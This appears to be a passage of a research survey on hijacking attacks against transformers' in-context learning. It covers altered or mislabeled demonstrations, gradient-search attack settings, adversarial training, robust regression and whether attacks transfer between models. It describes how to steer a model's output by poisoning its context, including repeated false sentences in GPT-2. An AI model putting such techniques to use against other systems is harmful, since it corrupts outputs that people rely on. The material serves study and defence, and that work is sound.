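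In classification, an attacker can't exaggerate a label but can still change a prediction by putting a mislabeled copy of the query in the context. Alparslan (2026) tested this in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, using transformers that predict the label of a table row from other rows in their context. The tests used 30 two-class datasets with up to 2,400 context rows. Replacing one context row with a mislabeled copy of the query flipped, on average, 53% of the correct predictions made by the model TabICL and 65% of those made by TabPFN. A correctly labeled copy flipped almost none, so the false label was responsible.

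The attack also works on some models that aren't transformers. When Alparslan trained other models on the same poisoned rows, random forests almost always changed their prediction, while logistic regression hardly ever did. Logistic regression fits one set of weights to all the rows, and a single row whose label can only be 0 or 1 has little influence on them.

### Regression that resists outliers

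Statisticians have long worked on regression methods that tolerate corrupted data. *Fast Robust Regression via Orthogonal Block Updates* (2026) includes tests with vertical outliers, where only the labels are wrong, and high-leverage outliers, where the inputs are unusual too. Vertical outliers correspond to label attacks. The high-leverage outliers are closer to a coordinated joint attack, because their labels all follow the same false regression rule.

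*NoMod* (2025), a cryptography paper, describes two of the standard methods. One is Huber regression, which penalises small errors by their square, as OLS does, but large errors only in proportion to their size. This limits how much a false label can affect the weights. It gives less protection against feature attacks, because an example's effect on the weights also grows with the length of its input vector.

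The other method, RANSAC, repeatedly fits a model to a small random subset of the data, counts how many of the remaining points agree with it, and keeps the model with the most agreement. The worked example has too few demonstrations for this, since any two determine a vector w and the third isn't enough to tell which pair to trust. Adding a fourth demonstration, with input (1,2) and label 5, fixes this. If the attacker then changes label 1 to 9.5, the weights (1,2) still fit three of the four demonstrations, and no other weights fit more than two. RANSAC finds (1,2) and predicts 4.

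On the noiseless test bed, RANSAC would defeat these attacks easily. If the attacker alters one demonstration, half of all subsets of 20 exclude it. If the attacker alters seven, about one subset in 240 excludes them all, so a computer would still find a clean subset almost instantly. Even if the attacker alters ten of the 40 demonstrations, the true w still fits more of them than any other vector does. It fits the 30 clean ones, while any other vector can fit at most 29 (the ten altered ones and 19 clean ones).

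This kind of search quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. With 200 dimensions and a tenth of the data corrupted, fewer than one subset in a billion would be clean. Noise makes the search harder, because even the right weights no longer fit the clean data exactly. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) describes an estimator with the best possible error rate when outliers can take any value, but computing it is intractable.

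The first efficient algorithms for least squares when an attacker can corrupt both inputs and labels appeared only in 2018, in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*. The paper also shows that no method can give a useful guarantee without some assumption about the data's distribution. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) considers an attacker who inspects the data before choosing which points to corrupt, as a hijacker does. In Huber's older model, the attacker adds bad points without seeing the good ones.

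*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) compares current efficient algorithms. The one it lists for Gaussian inputs with identity covariance needs on the order of d/ε² data points, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of the data the attacker corrupts. With 20 dimensions and one corrupted demonstration in 40, that is about 32,000 data points, ignoring constants and logarithms. These guarantees are therefore of little use for prompts with 40 demonstrations, though the algorithms may work better in practice.

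Some of the methods Adil and colleagues discuss are versions of gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent averages one gradient per data point, so a single extreme point can move the average anywhere. Robust gradient descent replaces the average with an estimate of the mean that tolerates outliers. The weakness described in the theorem therefore comes from plain averaging, so a transformer that resisted hijacking could still be running a form of gradient descent.

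Training a transformer on clean prompts does not favor a robust method, because OLS and RANSAC make the same predictions from 20 or more noiseless demonstrations.

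## How do standard transformers respond when they are attacked directly?

An attacker can control a linear transformer's prediction by altering one demonstration. The same is true of OLS if the attacker alters the demonstration's label. Anwar and colleagues tested whether standard transformers are equally easy to hijack. They trained GPT-2-style models with 2 to 16 layers on the standard test bed and attacked each model using its own weights.

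### The search for an attack

No formula gives the altered demonstration for a standard transformer, so the attacker must search for it. Anwar and colleagues picked some demonstrations at random, set their inputs or labels to zero, and then took 100 gradient steps on those numbers to lower the targeted attack error. The learning rate was 1 for inputs and 100 for labels, the values that worked best within 100 steps. They ran each attack on 1,000 prompts and three models trained from different random seeds.

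The attacker's target is

y_bad = (1 − α) w·x_query + α w⊥·x_query

where w⊥ is a random vector perpendicular to the prompt's hidden w. In the worked example, w is (1,2) and w⊥ could be (2,−1). The correct answer for the query (2,1) is 4, the target at α = 1 is 3, and the target at α = 0.5 is 3.5. A small α therefore asks for a slightly wrong answer, while α = 1 asks for the answer that an unrelated rule would give.

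The paper states that w⊥ has length d, which is 20 here, although a typical w has a length of only √20, or about 4.5. An attacker who changes one input can rarely push OLS's prediction beyond about 15 in either direction. Nearly half the targets at α = 1 would therefore be out of reach if w⊥ had length 20, but almost all would be within reach if it had length √20. The shorter length seems more likely, because attacks on a single input worked much better against OLS than attacks on a single label.

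### Inputs are easier to exploit than labels

Against 8-layer models with α = 1, changing one input was enough to bring the targeted attack error close to zero. Label attacks generally had to change several labels. Joint attacks behaved like feature attacks but were slightly more effective, mainly when the attacker could change only one demonstration. Results were similar for α = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

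The result for labels is more surprising. OLS, ridge regression and gradient descent are linear in the labels, so if a standard transformer computes any of them, an attacker should be able to control its prediction by changing one label. Either the transformer stops responding linearly when a label becomes extreme, or the search stopped before finding a label that works.

The second explanation is plausible because the same kind of search also did badly with single labels on OLS, where we know that an attack exists. The search on transformers used a much higher learning rate but only a tenth as many steps. How far it could move the predictions depends on how the gradient was computed. If the error was averaged over all 1,000 prompts, each prompt's step was a thousandth of its nominal size, and the search would have closed only about 40% of the gap to the target on a predictor as sensitive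 to its labels as OLS. If each prompt had its own gradient, the search would have overshot on the same predictor, and each step would have more than quadrupled the gap. Either way, the failed search is weak evidence that no attack exists.

The architecture of standard transformers also gives reason to expect a nonlinear response. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) proves that every prediction of a standard transformer lies within fixed bounds if the model normalises its last layer's output before reading off the answer, as GPT-2 does. Layer normalisation limits the length of any vector, so the readout can't produce arbitrarily large numbers. In experiments on one-dimensional linear functions, *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, 2024) found that predictions stopped at limits that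 were often close to the largest and smallest values in training.

These bounds show that a standard transformer cannot be linear in its labels over an unlimited range, but they don't explain why attacks on single labels did worse than attacks on single inputs. The feature attacks reached targets of the same kind, so those targets must have been within the bounds.

Layer normalisation offers a better explanation. In GPT-2, attention reads each position's vector only after it has been normalised. Each label has its own position, and the vector there starts as the label times a fixed direction, plus terms that don't depend on the label. As the label grows in magnitude, the normalised vector approaches a limit that depends only on the label's sign. Labels of 1,000 and 10,000 therefore pass almost the same information to the other positions, so the prediction has to level off.

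An extreme input loses its length in the same way but keeps its direction, which in 20 dimensions gives the attacker far more choice. This would explain the difference between feature and label attacks. But we can't tell from this argument how large a label must be before the response flattens. To move the OLS prediction by 5, an attacker has to change a typical label by about 31, seven times the usual size of a label. Training prompts hardly ever contain labels that large, so training does little to make the transformer respond to them as OLS would.

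A simple test would separate the two explanations. An attack on one label changes only one number, so it doesn't need a gradient search. We can keep the rest of the prompt fixed, vary one label from, say, −1,000 to 1,000, and plot the prediction. If the plot is a straight line that passes through y_bad, the gradient search stopped too early, and the attacker could have calculated the right label from any two points on the line. If the plot levels off or turns back before it reaches y_bad, the transformer's prediction is not linear in the label at extreme values. The slope at ordinary labels would also help to distinguish OLS from one-step gradient descent.

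### Depth and prompt length

Deeper models were not consistently more robust, although the 16-layer model has more than seven times as many parameters as the 2-layer one. We would expect this if extra layers mainly bring a model's predictions closer to those of OLS, since OLS is also easy to hijack.

Anwar and colleagues trained separate 8-layer models for each prompt length and attacked each model at the length it was trained on. Longer prompts made the models more robust when the attacker could alter a fixed number of demonstrations, but robustness was about the same at every length when the attacker could alter a fixed share of them.

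OLS and the trained linear transformer would show roughly the same pattern. The table gives the change per altered label that moves the prediction by 5 in 20 dimensions, using typical sizes and assuming that the attacker chooses the signs of the changes well:

| Predictor and attack | 40 demonstrations | 80 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLS, one label | 31 | 77 |
| OLS, a tenth of the labels | 8 | 10 |
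| Linear transformer, one label | 68 | 113 |
| Linear transformer, a tenth of the labels | 17 | 14 |

Each label has less influence in a longer prompt, so attacking a single label is harder. If the attacker can change a fixed share of the labels, a longer prompt also gives them more labels to change, and the two effects nearly cancel. We therefore cannot infer which algorithm a standard transformer uses from the effect of prompt length.

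He and Xing (2026), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, also study prompt length, but their attacker may shift every input in the prompt, including the query, as long as the combined size of the shifts stays below a limit. For a one-layer softmax transformer, they derive a bound on the gap between the error on training prompts and the error on new ones. In their experiments, this gap grew with the strength of the attack and shrank as prompts became longer. The effect of prompt length agrees with the result for GPT-2-style models, since a limit on the total change is closer to altering a fixed number of demonstrations than a fixed share of them.

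He and Xing also find that trainable positional encodings, the numbers that mark each position in the prompt, widen the gap, especially under attack. The order of the demonstrations doesn't matter in linear regression, so the encodings add parameters without adding useful information about the task. The GPT-2-style models also have trainable encodings, but nobody has measured how much these help hijacking attacks succeed.

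### Training on attacked prompts

In adversarial training, researchers attack a model while they train it and use the altered prompts as training data. At each training step, Anwar and colleagues took 5 gradient steps to build an attack on the current model, altering one or three demonstrations, and then trained the model to give the correct answer anyway. They compared adversarial pretraining, in which the model trained on attacked prompts from the start for 500,000 steps, with adversarial fine-tuning, in which it trained on clean prompts for 500,000 steps and then on attacked ones for 100,000.

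Both versions of adversarial training made the models much harder to hijack, with the largest improvement for feature attacks. Fine-tuning used a fifth as many adversarial steps as pretraining and worked about as well. The attacks were stronger in evaluation than in training, since the attacker took 100 gradient steps instead of 5 and computed new attacks against the hardened model.

Models trained against attacks that altered three demonstrations also resisted attacks that altered seven, especially when the training used feature or joint attacks. Training against feature attacks helped a lot against joint attacks, which is unsurprising because 20 of the 21 numbers in a demonstration belong to the input. Training against feature attacks helped only modestly against label attacks, and vice versa.

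Adversarial training can make a model less accurate on clean prompts. Accuracy fell very slightly after training on feature or joint attacks and moderately after training on label attacks.

Anwar and colleagues call this success surprising because robust regression is hard, but the tests used noiseless data, which makes the problem easier. Even RANSAC would defeat these attacks in that setting. The evaluation also relied on one search method with a limited number of steps, so a longer search, or one with several starting points, might still find attacks that work on the hardened models. Kumano notes that stronger attacks later broke many defences for image classifiers, though adversarial training has held up better than most.

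### What the hardened models cannot be computing

OLS has no adjustable settings, so any two models that compute it give the same answer to every prompt, attacked or not. Training therefore cannot make a model more robust while it still computes OLS. Since altering a few inputs is enough to hijack OLS, a model that resists the same search for altered inputs must compute something else on the attacked prompts.

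One-step gradient descent has an adjustable step size, but changing it gives little protection. Halving the step size forces the attacker to change a label by roughly twice as much, but it also halves the predictions on clean prompts. A model that kept reducing its step size would soon do little better than always predicting zero. The preconditioned version has the same problem. The hardened models stay accurate on clean prompts, so a smaller step size can't explain their robustness.

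Both arguments concern what the model does with the whole attacked prompt. A hardened model might still discard suspicious demonstrations and run least squares on the rest, which would be exactly OLS when the prompt is clean. It might instead run robust gradient descent. Nobody knows which algorithm these models learned. Anwar and colleagues suggest reverse-engineering it, partly because it could inspire better methods for robust regression.

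If the models do discard demonstrations, they could discard those that disagree with the others, as RANSAC does, or simply those with an unusually large input or label. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by limiting the attacker to inputs and labels of ordinary size. A false label of ordinary size can be recognised only by comparing the demonstration with others, so a model that only checked sizes would fail this test.

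### Robust algorithms in simpler models

Theorists have worked out what robust training produces in some simpler settings. Kumano studies linear transformers that classify points from two Gaussian clusters. The attacker shifts only the query, and the shift must be too small to cancel the difference between the clusters' centres.

Write μ for the vector from the midpoint between the clusters to the centre of one of them, and Σ for the covariance within each cluster. Without an attacker, the best classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ. With an attacker, the best weights are

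(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where τ grows with the distance the attacker may shift the query. This has the same form as the penalty in ridge regression. Suppose there are two dimensions with variances of 4 and 0.25, and μ is (1,1). The ordinary classifier then has weights (0.25, 4) and relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, so a small shift along that coordinate can change its answer. With τ = 1, which corresponds to shifts of up to about 0.82, the weights become (0.2, 0.8).

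Kumano proves that a deep enough linear transformer learns this robust rule through adversarial training and can then apply it to new tasks without further training. As the training data and the demonstrations grow without limit, its error under attack approaches the minimum. Ordinary training does not achieve this in general, even with unlimited data. The robust model can be less accurate on clean queries and needs more demonstrations. Here adversarial training only changes how the transformer weighs directions, so it would not protect against a false label in the prompt.

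*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests corrupted demonstrations on a one-layer linear transformer and on Mamba, an architecture designed to use less computation than the transformer on long inputs. The models classify inputs into two classes, and some of the demonstrations contain an added outlier pattern that makes their labels unreliable. Both models are trained on such prompts. The outliers at test time may be new, but they must be built from the patterns in the training outliers.

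The linear transformer generalises well only if fewer than half of the demonstrations are corrupted, while Mamba can tolerate a share close to 100%, given enough outliers in training. The linear transformer's result is compatible with the theorem that one demonstration can control it, because that theorem allows an altered label or input of any size. Here each label is 1 or −1 and the patterns have limited sizes, so each demonstration has roughly the same influence, and corrupted ones can make the prediction wrong only if there are enough of them.

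Mamba does better because it multiplies each demonstration's contribution by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the content of that demonstration and of those after it. In training, the gate learns to suppress demonstrations that contain an outlier pattern, so it filters out bad demonstrations by their appearance, without checking whether their labels fit the rest. Hardened GPT-2-style models might do something similar with softmax attention, but an attacker who knows the weights could try to avoid any pattern they detect.

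### Are deeper or larger models more robust?

*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that deeper transformers are more robust, but Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth. The two papers use "hijacking" for different attacks.

In Li, Zhang and colleagues' version, every demonstration is correctly labelled. The attacker moves the query just across the boundary between the two classes and gives it the label that is correct there. The test prompt contains only N copies of this example. The model can still classify the query correctly because the hidden vectors vary around a common mean, which it learned in training. The attack succeeds if the copies override this prior knowledge.

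The analysis treats an L-layer linear transformer as L steps of gradient descent that start from the learned mean. With N copies of one demonstration x, each step of size η on the summed squared error multiplies the gap between the model's prediction for x and the misleading label by 1 − ηN‖x‖². The squared length of x is about d, and the best step size for training prompts of length n is proportional to 1/(nL), up to logarithms. After all L steps, the fraction of the gap that remains is therefore roughly

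(1 − c/L)ᴸ, where c is proportional to Nd/n

A larger fraction means the model keeps more of its original prediction. This fraction increases with the number of layers, L, so deeper models resist longer, but the benefit soon levels off. With c = 0.5, the fraction is 0.50 for one layer and 0.60 for eight, and it never exceeds 0.61.

In experiments with linear transformers, deeper models were indeed more accurate on hijacked prompts, though accuracy fell towards 50% at every depth as the number of copies grew. Li, Zhang and colleagues report a similar trend in GPT-2 language models. Two repetitions of the sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" made a 12-layer model name basketball as his best sport, while it took 11 repetitions to get the same answer from a 36-layer model. The larger models are also wider, so depth may not be the only cause.

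These results are compatible with those for regression. On the standard regression test bed, w averages to zero, so a model has no prior answer to use and must infer everything from the demonstrations. A deeper model that relies more on its prior would gain nothing on this test bed.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) claim more broadly, in *Bigger Is Safer*, that the shift a linear transformer can tolerate grows with the square root of the dimension of its attention heads. Their attacker changes the distribution from which w is drawn, but every demonstration is still generated correctly from the new w. OLS makes no error under such a shift if there are enough noiseless demonstrations, but a single false label can control its prediction. Robustness to this kind of shift is therefore not evidence of robustness to hijacking.

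The proof also wrongly assumes that a trained single-layer linear transformer computes ridge regression. A single linear attention layer cannot do this, as Mahankali and colleagues pointed out. Even if it could, the ridge regression formula doesn't contain the head dimension, so two models that computed it with the same penalty would be equally robust, whatever their size. Zhang, Zhang and Liu's synthetic experiments do show tolerance growing at close to the predicted rate, but the ridge regression argument cannot explain why.

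## Do attacks transfer between transformers, gradient descent and least squares, and what does failure show?

An attacker can hijack one-step gradient descent, OLS and standard transformers, so a successful attack on a transformer doesn't show which algorithm it runs. We learn more by building an attack against one predictor and giving the altered prompt to another. If both compute the same function, they make the same prediction on any given prompt, so an attack that moves one predictor's output to y_bad must do the same to the other's.

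If two models compute the same function, every attack on the input does exactly the same harm to both, even if they store information differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* for networks whose hidden vectors are related by a linear transformation. Attacks on the hidden vectors usually don't transfer between such networks. If the transformation is a random rotation in 256 dimensions, the width of the standard transformers that Anwar and colleagues trained, an attack on one network's hidden vectors typically has about 6% of its original effect on the other network. Hijacking attacks change the prompt, so a difference in how two transformers encode the demonstrations cannot by itself explain a failed transfer.

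A failed transfer also tells us how much two predictors disagree at the least. Let T₁ be the targeted attack error of the predictor under attack, T₂ the error of the other predictor on the same altered prompts, and D the mean squared difference between their predictions. Then

√D ≥ √T₂ − √T₁

For example, if T₁ is 0.01 and T₂ is 9, the predictions typically differ by at least 2.9. A successful transfer shows only that the two agree on the tested prompts.

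Anwar and colleagues first published their three comparisons of this kind in *Adversarial Robustness of In-Context Learning in Transformers for Linear Regression* (2024), an earlier version of their paper.

### Attacks built for one gradient step

For the first comparison, Anwar and colleagues used the formulas from their theorem on linear transformers. These formulas use the weights that training should reach in theory, not those of any particular network. They replaced the input or the label of the first demonstration, varied α (which sets how far the target is from the correct answer), and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts and three random seeds per model.

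On linear transformers trained by stochastic gradient descent, the targeted attack error was close to zero for every α. This is a check on the method, because von Oswald and colleagues had already shown by comparing weights that such models perform one gradient step. On standard transformers of every depth, the same prompts made the predictions much less accurate but did not bring them close to the target. Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign that standard transformers do not implement one step of gradient descent.

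They are almost certainly right that deep transformers don't implement a single step of gradient descent, but few people claim otherwise. They cite *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* as showing that standard transformers learn something like a single step, yet that paper's abstract describes GPT-2 models' predictions as mimicking ordinary least squares (OLS). For deeper models, the gradient descent theory predicts many steps, about one per layer in the proof of *Linear Transformers Are Versatile In-Context Learners*. Standard transformers' low error on ordinary prompts had also ruled out a single step.

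OLS would fail this test in the same way. A feature attack can make its prediction badly wrong without bringing it near the target, as in the worked example, and a label attack would make it overshoot. On the standard test bed, the same attacked label typically moves OLS's prediction about one and a half times as far as the linear transformer's, though the ratio varies a lot. The standard transformers' response is therefore not evidence against OLS.

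Anwar and colleagues did not test gradient descent with many steps, Newton's iteration or ridge regression. Many-step gradient descent would have been easy to test with the feature attack, because a long input makes a fixed step size too large. In the worked example, gradient descent with step size 1 predicts 10 after one step on the attacked prompt and about −228 after two. On the standard test bed, with an altered input of length 15 and a step size of 2/3, the error in that input's direction would grow by a factor of about 3.4 per step and be more than a million times larger after 12 steps.

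A standard transformer that normalises its last layer's vector cannot output numbers of that size, so it cannot match plain gradient descent with a fixed step size on these prompts. It could still run a version of gradient descent that chooses its step size from the prompt. Newton's iteration with a suitable starting point for each prompt would converge to the OLS answer, and ridge regression with a small penalty would stay close to it. The first comparison therefore does not rule out most of the serious candidates.

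The label attack's average error is also hard to interpret, because the attack's formula divides by a number proportional to the dot product of the first input and the query. Among 1,000 random prompts, the smallest such dot product will be around 0.005 in absolute value, and the attack then needs a label of more than 50,000 to move the linear transformer's prediction by 5. On that prompt, OLS would miss the target by thousands. This one error would dominate the mean squared error, so the median error would be more informative.

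### Attacks on least squares and attacks on transformers

For the second comparison, Anwar and colleagues attacked OLS by gradient search, altering either three inputs or seven labels. They gave the altered prompts to standard transformers and measured the mean squared difference between the transformers' predictions and those of OLS. They then gave OLS the prompts from attacks on the transformers.

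When attacks altered inputs, some transformers stayed close to OLS on prompts from attacks on OLS, but prompts from attacks on transformers produced much larger differences between the two. When attacks altered labels, it mattered little which of the two was attacked, except with the 12- and 16-layer transformers. The 16-layer transformer behaved anomalously throughout, and the 2- and 12-layer transformers did so in some tests. The differences between transformers and OLS grew with α, whichever was attacked.

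Anwar and colleagues conclude that transformers and OLS agree less on prompts far from the training distribution, and that transformers probably have weaknesses that OLS lacks. The growth of the mean squared difference with α is weak evidence for the first conclusion. The distance from the correct answer to the target is proportional to α, so its square is proportional to α². If a transformer's prediction always moved 90% as far as that of OLS, the mean squared difference would be 100 times larger at α = 1 than at α = 0.1, although the transformer followed OLS equally well in both cases. To find out whether the agreement weakens, we would have to divide the mean squared difference by the squared distance to the target.

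The gap between the two directions of transfer is more interesting, but the two searches had different settings. The search against transformers took a tenth as many steps but used much higher learning rates, so for gradients of the same size it could move an input ten times as far and a label a thousand times as far. The prompts it produced may therefore have been stranger, and even a good approximation of OLS could fail on them.

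The label attacks count against this explanation, because their settings differed most between the two searches, yet the direction of transfer made little difference for most models. A fairer comparison would match the sizes of the altered inputs and labels. Research on image classifiers has the same problem, and *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that the field still needs consistent and fair ways to compare transfer.

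Even in a fair comparison, attacks could transfer better in one direction than the other. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) points out that transfer between classifiers is not symmetric, whereas a similarity score such as the one it uses is the same in both directions. So asymmetric transfer between OLS and a transformer doesn't tell us how similar they are overall.

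### How the search limits attacks on least squares

The search explains why attacks on a single label of OLS did so badly, although one label is enough to control the prediction.

Suppose the label's weight in the OLS prediction is h, and each step follows the gradient of the squared error on one prompt. With Anwar and colleagues' learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies the gap to the target by

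1 − 2 × 0.01 × h²

If h is 0.1, this factor is 0.9998, and 82% of the gap remains after their 1,000 steps. Closing 99% of it would take about 23,000 steps. With a learning rate of 50, the search would have reached the target in one step.

The same search works much better on inputs. On a clean, noiseless prompt, moving an input in the most effective direction changes the OLS prediction at a rate of h times the length of w (typically √20). The gap therefore shrinks about 20 times as fast at first. If that rate held, less than 2% of the gap would remain after 1,000 steps with the same h of 0.1. OLS looks more vulnerable to attacks on inputs here because the search has a steeper slope.

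Changing more labels also speeds up the search, because their squared weights add up. The table gives a rough estimate of how much of the initial targeted attack error remains after 1,000 steps, treating the weights as independent Gaussian numbers with a typical size of 0.16:

| Labels the attacker changes | Targeted attack error remaining |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 57% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 7 | 2% |

Anwar and colleagues observe that OLS and standard transformers are vulnerable in qualitatively similar ways. In both, a single label is harder to exploit than a single input, and attacks work better when they alter more demonstrations. For OLS, the limits of the search alone can produce both patterns, so the resemblance is little evidence that transformers compute OLS.

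This problem affects the second comparison less, because its attacks altered seven labels or three inputs. By the estimate above, the seven-label attack on OLS should have come close to its target. A one-label attack would have left many prompts almost unchanged, and we would learn little more from agreement on those than from agreement on ordinary prompts.

### Transfer between transformers

In the third comparison, Anwar and colleagues built attacks on one standard transformer and applied them to another, again altering three inputs or seven labels. Attacks transferred quite well between 3-layer or 6-layer models that had the same depth and differed only in their random seed. Transfer became steadily worse in deeper models. Across different depths, attacks transferred fairly well among small and medium models, but attacks built on large models transferred poorly to every other size.

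The deeper models have similar errors on ordinary prompts, regardless of seed. Anwar and colleagues therefore suggest that larger transformers with the same architecture and training recipe may learn different in-context learning algorithms.

If an attack moves one model's prediction to the target but leaves the other's far from it, at most one of the two models computes OLS on that prompt. We can conclude this without knowing the models' internal steps, and the same holds for ridge regression with a fixed penalty.

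Failed transfer alone doesn't show that the models run different algorithms in the sense that gradient descent differs from Newton's iteration. To conclude that, we need to know how often attacks fail to transfer between models that work alike.

### What research on image classifiers suggests

Most of the evidence on whether attacks transfer between models comes from image classifiers. An untargeted attack is meant to make a classifier choose any wrong class, and a targeted attack a particular one. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that untargeted attacks transferred easily between classifiers, while targeted attacks built by the methods of the time almost never did. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reported a mean expected targeted transfer rate of 0.02.

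Anwar and colleagues note that hijacking attacks are targeted, so we might expect them to transfer badly even between similar models. But later work found that some of the early failures to transfer targeted attacks happened because the attacks were weak. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2021 study in which simple targeted attacks transferred well once the researchers ran them for enough iterations.

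More iterations may improve transfer less in regression than in classification. A search against a classifier can keep making the wrong class more likely after the classifier predicts it, and the resulting margin can carry over to other models. But a search that minimises the squared distance to y_bad cannot improve further once the prediction reaches y_bad.

The same margin makes classification an easier test in general. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far they had to move images of handwritten digits before a classifier changed its answer. For a neural network, the average distance in the direction of an attack was 1.64, while the decision boundaries of two such networks were 0.32 apart. An attack of length 5 goes well beyond both boundaries and fools both networks. In regression, the prediction has to land on one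 number, so going past it counts as an error.

#### The effect of the random seed

Classifiers also show how much difference a random seed normally makes. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, propose transfer as a measure of how similar two models are. They attack each model, count how often the altered images fool the other, average the two percentages and take the logarithm. They applied this to 69 image classifiers and to versions of two of them, ResNet-50 and ViT-S, trained in different ways. Converted back to percentages, their average scores are roughly:

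| Difference between the two classifiers | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed | 69% | 67% |
| Optimisation settings | 57% | 68% |
| Training method | 26% | 31% |

For the 69 architectures, the corresponding figure is about 15%. Changing only the seed thus leaves most of the transfer intact.

Those attacks were untargeted, but Gupta and colleagues obtained a similar result for targeted ones. They trained ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their seeds and searched for a single perturbation that would make 20 images from one class look like another chosen class. The perturbation worked about as well or slightly worse on classifiers that were not used in the search. This makes the failure of attacks to transfer between large transformers more informative, because even targeted attacks normally transfer between models with different seeds.

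The classifiers' perturbation had to work on 20 images at once, whereas a hijacking attack only has to work on one prompt and can exploit the model's peculiarities on that prompt. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) notes that perturbations that work on many inputs tend to transfer better.

#### Other influences on transfer

*TRS* (2021) shows that transfer depends not only on how similar the two models are but also on how smooth they are, meaning how slowly their gradients change as the input changes. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), targeted attacks built on a more robust classifier transferred much better than those built on an ordinary one, which mostly failed to transfer. If small transformers are smoother than large ones, attacks built on them could transfer better for that reason alone.

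A successful transfer does not prove that two models use the same algorithm. Tramèr and colleagues found that the decision boundaries of logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks lie close together, so attacks often transfer between these quite different methods. They also constructed a dataset on which attacks fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models, so whether an attack transfers also depends on the data.

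In the worked example, the attack on label 3 transfers almost perfectly from one-step gradient descent to OLS, while the attack on label 2 has no effect on OLS. A researcher who tried only label 3 might conclude that the two methods were the same.

Hwang and colleagues' measure works only if the attack nearly always succeeds against the model it was built for. Otherwise a model can appear dissimilar to itself. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists such scores as one group among many measures of similarity. The scores rest on the assumption that similar models respond similarly to an attack built on one of them. Label attacks on standard transformers often missed their targets, so we should compare a transferred label attack's error with its error on the original model, not with zero.

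### How models that share an algorithm could fail the test

Two versions of gradient descent can make nearly the same predictions on ordinary prompts and still respond very differently to an attack. Suppose both take 100 steps, one with step size 0.5 and the other with 0.6. On the standard test bed, the variation s of the inputs along any direction is usually below about 3, so both converge and end up close to OLS.

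Suppose an attacker replaces one input with a vector of length 10, a little over twice the usual length. This can raise the largest s to about 3.7. With step size 0.5, each step multiplies the error in that direction by −0.85, and the method still converges. With step size 0.6, the factor is −1.22, and after 100 steps the error is about 400 million times larger. We could not predict from an attack on one version how the other would respond, although most people would say that both run gradient descent.

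The test correctly distinguishes the two versions if "the same algorithm" means the same function of the prompt. But if it means the same procedure with possibly different settings, no single failed transfer can show that two algorithms differ.

A transformer that approximates OLS could also fail because of its own errors. Write its prediction as

f = g + e

where g is the OLS prediction and e is the transformer's error. On ordinary prompts e is small, but it may still change quickly when someone alters a demonstration. Let ∇g and ∇e be the gradients of the two parts with respect to the entries that the attacker can change.

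A small step in an attack on OLS follows ∇g. If the attacker can change three inputs, which together contain 60 numbers, then ∇e is probably almost perpendicular to ∇g, since unrelated directions in 60 dimensions usually are. The step therefore changes e very little, and the transformer's prediction moves about as far as the OLS prediction does.

A step in an attack on the transformer follows ∇g + ∇e, which exploits the error too. If the two gradients are perpendicular, OLS moves only a fraction of the distance that the transformer moves:

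‖∇g‖² / (‖∇g‖² + ‖∇e‖²)

If ∇e is twice as long as ∇g, this fraction is one fifth. The same formula applies when we transfer an attack from one transformer to another with a different seed, if their errors are unrelated. Attacks would then transfer well from OLS to transformers, but poorly from transformers to OLS and between transformers.

This is close to what Anwar and colleagues found for feature attacks on some of the models. It may also explain why direction mattered less for label attacks. Those attacks changed only seven numbers, and unrelated directions are less likely to be nearly perpendicular in seven dimensions than in 60. So the second and third comparisons are compatible with a group of transformers that all approximate OLS, each with its own errors.

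However, this explanation accounts for the effect of depth only if deeper models have steeper errors, which is plausible but would need to be measured. It also doesn't explain why the 16-layer model's predictions differed from those of OLS whichever of the two was attacked. Finally, it treats the attack as a series of small steps, although the altered inputs and labels may end up very large.

Attacking several transformers at once would help to show whether attacks fail to transfer because the models make unrelated errors or because they learned different algorithms. If the errors of different seeds are unrelated, they partly cancel when we average the models' predictions. With ∇e twice as long as ∇g, a step in an attack on the average of eight models would change a ninth model's prediction about two thirds as much as it changes the average. In an attack on a single model, a step would change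 another model's prediction only one fifth as much as the attacked model's. If each seed had learned a different algorithm, averaging would improve transfer much less.

There is some precedent for attacking several models at once to improve transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues were the first to achieve a large amount of targeted transfer, and they did it by attacking several classifiers at once. Gupta and colleagues saw no clear benefit from using more models, but their attacks on a single model already transferred well.

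### What "implements OLS" still claims

A defender of the OLS theory can reply that all of these disagreements occur on prompts unlike the training data, where any learned approximation becomes less accurate. This is reasonable up to a point. Rounding errors also make an ordinary computer program for least squares fail on extreme inputs, and we still say that it computes least squares.

But the program's errors are small over a very wide range of inputs. If someone defending the claim that a transformer implements OLS excuses every disagreement between the two outside the training distribution, the claim means only that the transformer predicts well on prompts like those in its training, as any well-trained model does.

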